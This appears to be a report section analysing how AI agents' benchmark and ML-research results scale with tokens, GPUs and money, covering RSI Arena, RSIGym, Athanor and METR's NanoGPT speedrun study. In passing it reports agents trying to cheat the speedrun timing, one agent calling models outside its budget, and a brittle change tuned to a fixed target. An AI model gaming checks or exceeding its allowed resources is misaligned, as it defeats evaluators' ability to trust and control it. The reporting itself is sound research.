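| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

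TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by less than half. Per doubling, that gain is close to the one on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Scores on SWE-bench Pro and HealthBench both rose by 0.3 points, but on HealthBench this took more than nine doublings.

These figures also explain an apparent conflict with AISI's statement that larger budgets raised performance on coding tasks by about 25%. That increase starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues start from the much larger budgets that evaluators already use for coding, by which point most of the gain has happened. The same curve can therefore show either a large benefit from more compute or a plateau, depending on the starting budget.

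The averages hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. But the test included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so one or two of them could change this pattern.

Cybersecurity tasks showed the clearest continued gains. All ten models tested on AISI's set of 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a much longer exercise called The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can therefore mean that the agent is stuck or that it has little left to gain, and only the height of the curve shows which.

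AISI's other finding helps in choosing which budgets to test. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on tasks that would take a week of work. An hour-long task takes a person 60 times as long as a one-minute task, but it took agents roughly a thousand times as many tokens. Tasks vary a lot around this trend, so it is only a guide to the right order of magnitude.

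For its short hacking challenges, AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A twentyfold increase is about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by an average of roughly 50–60%. This is a large return, but an agent still needs more than twice the budget for a task twice as long.

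### Returns when the task is machine learning

The benchmarks above mostly have answers that are right or wrong, but a research agent usually has to improve something. The first careful comparisons of budgets for that kind of work date from 2024.

*RE-Bench* set seven open-ended research-engineering problems and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts gained much more from extra time than the AI agents of 2024 did. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

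*MLE-bench* (2024) measured how often agents would have won a medal in 75 Kaggle competitions. The best setup, OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, won at least bronze in 16.9% of the competitions, and in 34.1% when any of eight attempts could count. The eight-attempt figure is generous because it credits the agent with the submission that has the best hidden score, which a real user couldn't see when choosing among the eight. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%, or about 1.5 points per doubling of time.

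Two years later, Hambardzumyan and colleagues used 30 of these competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. The scores at 3 and 24 hours come from the same runs. The table gives average percentile ranks on the hidden test, where 100 would mean beating every human entrant.

| Version of the agent | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Gain per doubling, 3–24 h | Gain per doubling, 24–72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
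| Gemini 3.1, 8 GPUs | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.0, 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.0, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs, self-chosen evaluation | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 |

In every version, doubling the running time improved the agent's ranking less after the first day than before it. This is partly because each further step up the ranking means beating stronger competitors. The single-GPU version gained the most from extra time because it had the most room to improve.

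The return also depends on which resource grows. At 72 hours, the agent scored 13 points higher with four GPUs than with one, but going from four to eight added nothing measurable. More time still helped, as the four-GPU version gained 5.3 points between 24 and 72 hours. A company that tested only the doubling from four to eight GPUs would have wrongly concluded that the agent could not use a larger budget.

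Upgrading the model helped more than either. With Gemini 3.1, the agent achieved in three hours what took a full day with Gemini 3.0. The upgrade therefore had the same effect as three doublings of running time, although how much money it saved depends on the two models' prices.

The version that evaluated itself made normal progress on the first day and none afterward. Earlier researchers had seen the same pattern and attributed it to overfitting. They thought the agent had tuned its programs so closely to the validation data that the programs no longer worked on other data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation under the hidden evaluation by choosing the final program in two ways, once using the data that had guided the search and once using data that had played no part in it. Overfitting should have made the first method's choices worse as the search went on. Instead, the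 test results kept improving and the two methods differed very little, so the researchers attribute the stall to lucky splits and faulty code. They warn that real overfitting may still appear with larger budgets.

They also fitted a formula to predict the percentile rank P from the number of GPUs, N, and the hours, t:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1).

The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Because the two logarithms are multiplied, an extra GPU raises g more in a longer run. The first equation keeps P below 100. The formula fits the Gemini 3.0 runs closely. To test it on a model not used in the original fit, the researchers kept β, adjusted the other two constants using Gemini 3.1 runs with one and two GPUs, and predicted the results with eight. The typical error was 3.6 points. This is accurate enough to roughly predict an agent's final score, but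 Gemini 3.1 gained only 1.6 points between 24 and 72 hours, so the forecast could not have shown whether the last two days were worth paying for.

### Giving agents money to spend

FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, comes closest to measuring what a buyer has to decide, which is how much to spend on an agent. It gives an agent 12 hours on a computer without a GPU and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 per task for training compute, data and calls to other models. The 21 tasks include training language models, computer vision and games. The agent receives only a few validation examples, and its finished model must run without an internet connection on a large hidden test that differs from those examples.

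*Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 with a $10 budget, 52.4 with $50 and 58.8 with $200. The raw gains are misleading because the budget grew fivefold (2.3 doublings) in the first step and fourfold (two doublings) in the second. Per doubling, the score rose by 3.0 points and then 3.2. There was no sign of flattening, but three budgets are too few to distinguish a straight line on a log scale from the middle of an S-shaped curve.

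When each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, each extra point costs more as the budget grows. Between $10 and $50, an extra point cost about $6 per task. Between $50 and $200, it cost about $23, and if the trend held, it would cost about $65 between $200 and $400.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the benchmark, scored 25.5 with a $10 budget and 29.6 with $200, a gain of just under one point per doubling. Keeping the $10 budget and switching to Opus 5.5 instead would have added 20 points. A gain as small as Kimi's is also hard to measure. If the change from $10 to $200 varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 21 tasks would have a standard error of 2.2, and a gain of 4.1 would be only marginally distinguishable from zero.

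*Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) reports that a human researcher scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200, a gain of 2.3 points per doubling of the budget. Opus 5.5 gained more per doubling, narrowing its gap with the researcher from 10.6 points to 7.3. In RE-Bench, people gained more than agents from a larger budget. RE-Bench used different tasks and varied time rather than money, so the comparison isn't a clean measurement of change since 2024. It does suggest that weak returns from agents of that period are a poor guide to what current agents can do with more resources.

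### Why some agents gain so much more than others

Extra attempts help more when the agent can tell whether they worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents often can't check an answer themselves, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where agents can run code and look at the result, this feedback made no significant difference to how many tasks they eventually solved. But on TerminalBench, agents with feedback achieved 90% of their gain from resubmitting within 5 submissions, compared with 14 without it.

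Bad feedback can be as damaging as no feedback. In the competition experiments, the self-evaluating agent had a score for every candidate but still made no gains in its last two days. Slow feedback also limits an agent, because it leaves fewer results to build on.

The benefit of splitting a budget among independent attempts depends on feedback in a different way. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. The split raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-bench Pro. On FrontierMath, the three newest configurations that did worse with the split included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Even where the split helps, a user must be able to recognize the right answer among the ten to benefit from it.

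Newer models generally make better use of a large budget, but the advantage shrinks as they approach the top of the scale. Gemini 3.1 gained less than Gemini 3.0 after the first day, both in absolute terms and as a share of its remaining gap to a perfect rank (9% versus 15%). Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on FrontierML also show that a recent release date doesn't guarantee good use of a large budget. The ResearchGym agent that stalled after nine hours used GPT-5, which was also one of the two models that leveled off early on FrontierMath. The agent's plateau is evidence about that model and harness, so it is a weak reason to limit a current agent to nine hours.

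Asking a model to reason harder is another way to raise a budget, but it doesn't always improve accuracy or increase spending. HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton, lists results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of published papers. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives the model's accuracy as 42.2% in one harness and 33.3% in another. *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* gives 42.2% and 31.1% at the higher effort setting. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the drop in the second harness amounts to one task. The high-effort runs also cost about a tenth less than the others, so the setting did not make the agent spend more. Changing the harness had a much larger effect. The entry *Claude Opus 4.5* records 77.8% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, at roughly half the cost of the 42.2% run.

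Much research has no quick test of success. It may take weeks to learn whether an agent chose a good question or judged an explanation correctly. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on coding and optimization. That result compares successive models, so it is little evidence of what one model would gain from a doubled budget. Measuring that gain would first require a reliable way to score the work, perhaps with experts judging the results without knowing how much compute each run used.

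## Large GPU budgets for agents that train language models

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. It takes a great deal of GPU time, and in 2026 several research groups gave the whole job to agents. *RSI Arena* (Huang and colleagues) gave ten agents the same large GPU budget. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) doubled the GPU budget of two agents. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how a model improved as a team of four agents spent nearly $12,000.

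### Ten agents with the same allowance

The agents in RSI Arena started from the same NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters and chose their own data and training methods. Huang and colleagues gave each final model two scores, which the agents could not see during the run. Benchmark progress is the median, over 12 benchmarks, of how much the agent's model closed the gap between the raw model and NVIDIA's own assistant version. The human rating comes from blind votes between pairs of answers, adjusted for length and formatting. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

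| Agent | GPU-hours used | Model credit used | Benchmark progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | $288 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | $299 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | $53 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | $45 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | $16 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | $51 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | $7 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | $127 | 45% | 938 |
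| Step 5 Preview | 637 | $49 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | $116 | 41% | 887 |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, and the best assistant matched NVIDIA's own version, which voters rated at 1,094. But the agents that used more GPU time did not do better. The rank correlation between GPU-hours and human rating was −0.21, and between GPU-hours and benchmark progress it was −0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and voters rated its model above those of Muse Spark and DeepSeek, which each used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

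That last comparison is weaker than it looks. On the benchmarks, Gemini's model was level with DeepSeek's and slightly behind Muse Spark's. Its 43-point lead over Muse Spark's model in the voter ratings is within the margin of error, with overlapping 95% intervals of 935 to 1,024 and 892 to 988. DeepSeek's model did clearly worse with voters, but its typical answer was 61 tokens long, and voters chose the longer answer in 72% of decisive votes. DeepSeek might have closed much of that gap without more GPU time.

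### Where the GPU-hours went

The agents spent much of their time getting training to run. Three of them started by trying to train all of the model's weights, instead of a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter, and lost their first hours to memory errors. GLM-5.3 gave up on a standard training program after seven hours and 39 test jobs and wrote its own, which ran about seven times faster. Kimi K3 needed 13 hours for setup, and later five consecutive eight-GPU jobs ran out of memory. Step 5 Preview found that two supposedly new models were identical to earlier versions because their training had crashed, although the cluster had marked the jobs as complete. Of the 5,391 GPU jobs in the first stage, 73% finished.

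The agents also sometimes blocked each other by reserving so much system memory that other jobs could not start, even though GPUs were free. On one node, four of MiniMax's jobs left four GPUs idle and blocked one of GLM-5.3's. Huang and colleagues eventually had to cap the memory each job could reserve.

Even successful training often contributed nothing to the final model. GPT-6 Astra used 761 GPU-hours, but by its own account the jobs that produced its winning model took only 8.7. About half of its GPU time went into full-weight training runs whose models it never submitted. The other 750 hours were not all wasted, since some failed experiments are a normal part of research. But total GPU-hours measure the whole search, which in this case used almost 90 times as much compute as training the winning model.

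Agents could change their nominated final model any number of times. GPT-6 Astra made its last nomination at hour 43 of 144 and Muse Spark at hour 56, and both kept training for days afterward without changing their nominations. Six other agents nominated their final models in the last 14 hours, so they at least judged their later work to be better.

The agents had limited means of judging their models, which they compared using tests they wrote themselves. These tests ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Gemini's model scored 98.89 out of 100 on Gemini's own 128-item test, but had closed only 41% of the gap on the official benchmarks. Because the score was already near the maximum, Gemini couldn't use the test to tell how much further training would help, which may be why it stopped so early.

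### What a comparison of ten agents can show

With ten agents, a rank correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A 95% confidence interval around −0.21 runs from roughly −0.75 to +0.5, so the data are consistent with a strong negative relationship, no relationship or a fairly strong positive one. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with ten agents would detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 30 agents.

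Each agent was a different model and decided for itself how much compute to use, which is a larger problem that more agents would not fix. Suppose every agent gains five points of progress whenever it doubles its GPU-hours. A strong agent reaches 60% after 100 GPU-hours and stops at 200 with 65%. A weak one reaches 30% after 100 and continues to 800, where it has 45%. Extra compute helped both, yet the agent that used more finished 20 points lower. Huang and colleagues ran each agent once instead of repeating the run with different allowances, so their results can't separate the effect of compute from the ability of the model. Two agents also joined about two days late, with the full allowance but less time to use it.

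Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) shows roughly how much agents differ when they have the same resources. In its post-training task, every agent has 30 hours on 16 GPUs to improve a Qwen model at financial research. The original model answers 35.4% of the hidden questions correctly. Of the 27 agents on the leaderboard, seven beat that score, and only four beat it by more than one percentage point. The best agent raised the score to 44.5%, while seven lowered it to below 10%. Differences this large between agents could easily hide a useful gain from extra compute.

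The number of experiments an agent ran was also a poor guide to how well it did. In another of Vals AI's tasks, agents had 24 GPU-hours to improve a program that trains a small language model. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the other agents, while Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth.

### A second stage with human feedback

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent three more days, 500 GPU-hours, $150 of credit and the votes on its own model. The agents used only 2,880 of 5,051 GPU-hours and spent only $541 of $1,500. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the rating gap between their model and NVIDIA's version, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The median change in benchmark progress was only two percentage points.

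Changes in rating and benchmark progress showed little correlation across agents (−0.19). DeepSeek's model gained 172 rating points and four points of benchmark progress, as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. MiniMax's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring programs required.

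DeepSeek and MiniMax were also the only two agents to use up their GPU allowance. They made the largest and third-largest gains with voters, so heavy GPU use looks worthwhile by that measure, but one of them did worse on benchmarks than every other agent. The apparent benefit of a larger budget therefore depends on which kind of improvement counts. This stage also introduced the votes, the extra time and the extra compute together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

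GPT-6 Astra again made a large gain with little compute. It used 132 GPU-hours, and its benchmark progress rose from 76% to 87%. The agent reported that the training run behind this second model took 0.8 GPU-hours.

### Doubling the money in RSIGym

The agents in RSIGym work on a computer without a GPU and buy training, testing and other services with a fixed allowance. Meng and colleagues asked six agents to improve a Qwen model and its harness on five benchmarks, with $500 for each benchmark. The agents' own model calls did not count toward this budget. An agent's overall result is the average share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed.

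Here the agents that spent more generally did better. Claude Opus 5 spent $1,910 of its $2,500 and finished first, closing 48% of the gap. GPT-6 Sol spent $162 and finished last, closing 21%. Across all six agents, the published totals give a rank correlation of 0.89 between spending and results, which is barely statistically significant with so few agents. Meng and colleagues stress that the order of the top four does not follow their spending. The overall correlation is no easier to interpret than the negative one in RSI Arena, because GPT-6 Sol's low spending and poor results may have the same cause. It chose to stop early and submitted two of its systems without completing a test of them.

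The better evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who repeated four runs with the same agents and a budget of $1,000 instead of $500. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each worked on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Three of the four scores rose. Astra's gains were small, amounting to 7 of 300 attempts and 5 of 267. Opus 5 improved by more on the software bugs but scored 0.06 lower on Terminal-Bench, even though it spent $869 instead of $440.

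If every attempt were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of just under 0.04. Astra's gains were about 0.02, so they could easily be noise, and so could Opus 5's loss. This calculation leaves out variation between research runs, which can't be estimated from four single runs. The agents also weren't short of money, since none of the runs used up its allowance. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5 spent about 88% of the smaller allowance and 87% of the larger one, so it seems to have scaled its plans to the money available.

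Another problem is that the agents could test their candidates during a run on the same tasks that decided the final score. With a larger budget they could run more of these tests, so even a clear gain at $1,000 could have come partly from choosing a candidate that suited those particular tasks. Meng and colleagues audited the submitted systems and found no training on the test tasks. They excluded one run in which Opus 5 had found a way to call models outside its budget.

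Using more of the budget for training often made the model worse. In eight of ten comparisons with the same harness and tasks, the more heavily trained candidate scored lower, and in the other two it solved one more task. Most of these tests were small, and ten coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 11% of the time. In one clear success, DeepSeek's training raised the share of software bugs that the model fixed in development from 34% to 60%, mainly because the model learned to call its tools correctly.

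In another run, an agent spent money without testing the right thing. Opus 5 could change only the training data, and it trained nine versions of the model for $469. It increased the data from 45 examples to 1,691, but the scores stayed between 3% and 6%. The agent eventually found that its data format mixed the model's reasoning into its answers, which taught the model not to reason. After it corrected the format, a version trained on 690 examples scored 10% in development. That version scored 7.9% on the official test, below the untrained model's 10.5%.

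Meng and colleagues also report a case of selection noise. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to improve itself, and it compared versions on six tasks. The original weights scored 0.58 and the best fine-tuned version scored 0.75, a difference of about one solved task. On the full set of 37 tasks, the chosen version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567. The agent had relied on the six tasks for its choice because it had canceled the full test of another candidate.

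### What $11,800 bought in Athanor

Zhou and colleagues asked four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight GPUs, to work as a team to post-train one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. A software environment ran the agents' jobs, scored their models and kept their records. The campaign lasted 104 hours. The costs below use a rental price of $3.49 per GPU-hour.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
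| Training | about 1,790 | about $6,200 |
| Evaluating models | about 730 | about $2,500 |
| Generating samples, mostly for training data | about 560 | about $2,000 |
| The agents' own model calls | – | $1,074 |
| Total | 3,086 | about $11,800 |

The agents' model calls made up only 9% of the bill, so making the agents themselves cheaper would save little money. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish and used no tokens while they waited. Jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for about 75%.

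The model started at 16 points on a set of six tasks the agents could see. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending and about 60 after $2,400. The model the team finally submitted averaged 66.1, and the agents first tested it after $10,300. Each point cost about $130 between 50 and 60, and about $1,300 after that. Even the gain per doubling of the budget fell, from about nine points to about three.

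Luck explains little of the late rise. When the agents retested 23 of their best models, the first scores turned out to be only 0.4 points too high on average. The final model also did well on hidden tasks that the agents did not know existed. When it was later measured with longer answers allowed, it scored 48.2 on those tasks, up from 9.2 for the raw model and about level with the developer's own assistant version at 47.9. The developer's reasoning version of the same model was still far ahead at 63.0. The campaign clearly produced real improvement, but Zhou and colleagues plotted costs only against the visible scores, so it is unclear how much of the last six points carried over to the hidden tasks.

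Some of the largest gains took little compute. One agent noticed that its model often repeated itself when it always chose the most likely next word, the setting used in five of the six visible tests. Reinforcement learning had not fixed this because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely looped. The agent switched a quarter of the training answers to ones generated by always choosing the most likely word and rebuilt its set of problems, and the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. Later, the agents averaged the weights of each other's models and exaggerated the difference from the raw model's weights. This raised the team's best score from 61.7 to 65.5 with no further training, although the agents still had to test the results.

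The training steps that produced the final model used about 640 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of the total. The rest went to testing, generating data and the many branches the agents abandoned.

Zhou and colleagues ran one campaign, so nobody knows how much the result would vary, or what the same team would have achieved with an assigned budget of $2,400. They had also improved the environment after watching agents struggle in earlier campaigns, and the $11,800 doesn't include the cost of that work.

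### Compute, engineering or choice of experiment

To find out what holds agents back, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, changed an agent's strategy while keeping its remaining budget the same. The agents had ten hours to train a small model. In the middle of a run, a person told the agent to switch to a different training strategy. On all three benchmarks, the agent did better with this instruction than when it continued by itself from the same point, by up to 17.4 points.

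Agents rarely change strategy unprompted. Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 earlier runs and found that only 2.1% of successive training experiments changed the strategy. In one set of runs, a second agent reviewed the work and made suggestions. The main agent accepted all 22 suggestions that refined its current approach and none of the 21 that would have changed it. Given more tokens, agents mostly kept refining the same approach. On school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points.

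The instruction came from a person who had a better strategy in mind, so the experiment measures the value of good advice as well as the agent's willingness to switch. The agent was also the older Opus 4.6. The newer agents in Athanor moved through four training methods without any research advice. But all four agents chose the same public dataset as their main source within the first hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. Two later attempts to restart from different data scored lower, and the team dropped them.

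*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a single agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours designing image classifiers. One early idea produced about 80% of the agent's improvement on CIFAR-10. A long plateau followed, which ended after the researchers gave the agent access to scientific papers and allowed broader code changes. Several things changed at once, so access to the papers may not be the reason the plateau ended, but the underlying model stayed the same.

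In RSI Arena, engineering was the most common limit. Four agents used more than 90% of their GPU-hours and may have needed more, though one of them, Muse Spark, had chosen its final model by hour 56. Grok 4.7 ran out of model credit, so more money might well have helped it. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini had GPU time left over, and better tests of their own models would probably have helped them more.

Every agent in RSIGym had money left, so the budget was not the limit. The services had also removed most of the engineering work, which leaves the choice of experiment as the limit: whether to train harder or repair the harness, how carefully to test, and when to stop.

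In Athanor, compute limited progress at first. The GPUs were almost always busy, and more of them would have brought the early gains sooner. After the first day or so, the main limit was the range of ideas, because the agents kept combining and refining similar versions of the same model. Another eight GPUs at that point would probably have gone to more variations on a recipe that had already produced most of the gains it could.

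## A costed example: agents speeding up NanoGPT training

The post-training campaigns show only what agents spend. In July 2026, METR compared agents' spending with what people would have charged for the same improvement, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### The speedrun

Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 GPUs, and the clock stops when its loss on a held-out sample of web text reaches 3.28. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Contestants can change the architecture, the low-level code and the optimizer (the rule for updating the model's weights), but not the hardware or the target.

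The first entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026, contestants had set 82 records and cut the time to under 90 seconds. In a note that month, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents. The contest is much smaller in scale than commercial training, but some of its results carry over, such as Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun that is now widely used elsewhere.

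Most new records save less than two seconds, and the same code can run at different speeds on different machines. A contestant therefore runs both the current record and the new version on their own hardware, and the official time falls by the difference between the two runs. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, the contestant's rerun of it took 86.74, and the new version took 86.22. The new official record was 0.52 seconds lower, at 85.58.

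### METR's six runs

METR ran six models, starting each from record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for model calls and GPU time. It had 32 GPUs, enough for four trainings at once. The harness pushed agents to keep working because they often say they are finished before trying very hard.

At $3.49 per GPU-hour, the price used for Athanor above, one 85-second training run on eight GPUs costs about 66 cents, plus the cost of start-up time. METR told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and to confirm promising ones with eight. Eight runs would cost about $5, so careful measurement is cheaper here than in most machine-learning research.

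METR had first tried an older starting point, record 12, which takes about five minutes. But the models remembered some of the later records, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78. Starting from record 78 has the opposite problem, because it already includes work by agents, such as the AI-generated record 72, so it may leave fewer of the improvements that agents find easily.

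Agents also tried to cheat in early versions of the task. In the final version, they could edit only the model and its training loop. Protected code timed each run, checked that the model started untrained, and calculated the loss from the model's predictions.

### What remained after fresh runs and a review

After the agents finished, METR re-validated their solutions using fresh runs that had played no part in selecting them. It reran every solution with a claimed improvement, and the three best solutions from each $500 of spending, more than 40 times each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1%, or 0.9 seconds.

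The agents had measured larger gains during their runs, adding up across the main changes to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.65% for GPT-5.5. If those gains don't overlap, re-validation cut the first total by about a quarter and the second by about two fifths. GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, as many as in the earlier timing example, so some of its best changes probably scored well by chance.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review ten main changes by the two models, because fresh runs can't show whether a change would be useful outside this exact contest. The maintainer would have merged seven of them into the contest's code. METR estimates that these seven account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves about 0.8 and 0.4 seconds.

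The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's new data loader. While the GPUs train on one batch of text, the CPU prepares the next, and any delay leaves the GPUs idle. GPT-5.5 found the problem by examining how long each training step took, then rewrote the code to copy documents straight into reusable memory, which saved about 0.4%. A similar change could help anyone whose GPUs wait for data.

One of the brittle changes that the maintainer rejected also came from GPT-5.5. It froze part of the network just before training reached the target loss, which saved about 0.5% by skipping two of the large calculations needed to update the weights. The change would pass re-validation every time, because each fresh run has the same target.

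Many of the other changes adjusted settings, such as the length of a training stage or the amount of earlier text the model could see. The maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models.

The agents had not run out of things to improve. The next 13 records cut the time from 85.56 to 67.56 seconds, or 21%, according to the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). The contestants who set them had months instead of the agents' five days, and some may have used agents themselves.

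### The expenditure horizon

METR summarizes each run with an expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which an agent and people would make equal progress. If A(x) is the agent's percentage speedup after x dollars and c is what people need to spend for a 1% speedup, the horizon is the x at which

A(x) = x / c.

Below this budget, the agent makes more progress than people would for the same money, and above it people make more. METR's main estimate for c is $2,500, but it also calculated the horizons for two other values of c.

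| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

People spend $2,500 per 1% of speedup, so at its $3,300 horizon Opus 4.8 had achieved about 1.3%, the same as people would have for that money. A full $10,000 run reached about 1.5%, which would have cost people about $3,750. These horizons also count changes that the maintainer would reject. People could have produced the mergeable part of Opus 4.8's speedup for about $2,250, and that of GPT-5.5's for about $1,250.

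If people need only $1,000 per 1% speedup, both horizons fall almost to zero, because the agents' early progress was too slow to match people at that price. If people need $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon is more than METR spent on any run. The $14,400 figure is what people would spend on a 1.44% speedup at that rate, and it assumes that the agent would find nothing more after its money ran out.

The horizon compares total spending, so it isn't the best point to stop. A buyer who could hire people instead would stop the agent earlier, when an extra dollar spent on the agent buys less progress than an extra dollar spent on people.

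A better harness could save on experiments, which took 70–90% of the money in most runs. METR argues that this would barely move the horizon, and the table lets us check. Dividing all the agent's costs by four is equivalent to multiplying the human cost by four, then dividing every dollar figure by four. At a human cost of $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon would therefore be a quarter of its $14,400 horizon at $10,000 per 1%, or $3,600 instead of $3,300. METR is right in this case, because the agent had already found most of what it was going to find. But cheaper experiments matter much more when human work is cheap. If people need only $1,000 per 1%, cutting the agent's costs by 60% would raise the horizon from $120 to $1,320.

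### What people need for a 1% speedup

To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that add up to 9.8%, or about 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but their total for the six records was 37% below what the contestants recalled, so METR scaled them up to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

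The records behind this average vary widely. One of the six took 5 hours and saved 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and saved 0.3%. That is a range of about $600 to $8,000 per 1%, nearly as wide as the range between METR's two alternatives. The model's time estimates don't narrow this range much, because they agreed only weakly with the contestants' recollections. One contestant reported spending 40 hours on a record that the model estimated took about 7.

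METR probably missed some of the human work, too. One contestant reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion not tied to any particular record. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each, more than doubling the average of 24 hours for the six records. METR also left out the research papers contestants borrowed from and the people who tried but never set a record. It ignored contestants' GPU costs, but these were only about $3,000–4,000 per person across all their records. All these omissions lead METR to underestimate both the cost of human work and the agents' horizons.

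Using one price for every 1% speedup also assumes steady progress. METR found that the hours needed for a 1% speedup stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, and that no single record in that period cut the time by more than 8%. The record fell less steadily over calendar time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that it stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell quickly.

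The steady pattern ended after METR's study. One record combined several changes and cut the time from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds. Text on the web often repeats phrases and whole passages, so Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which were mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens usually follow a given sequence in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

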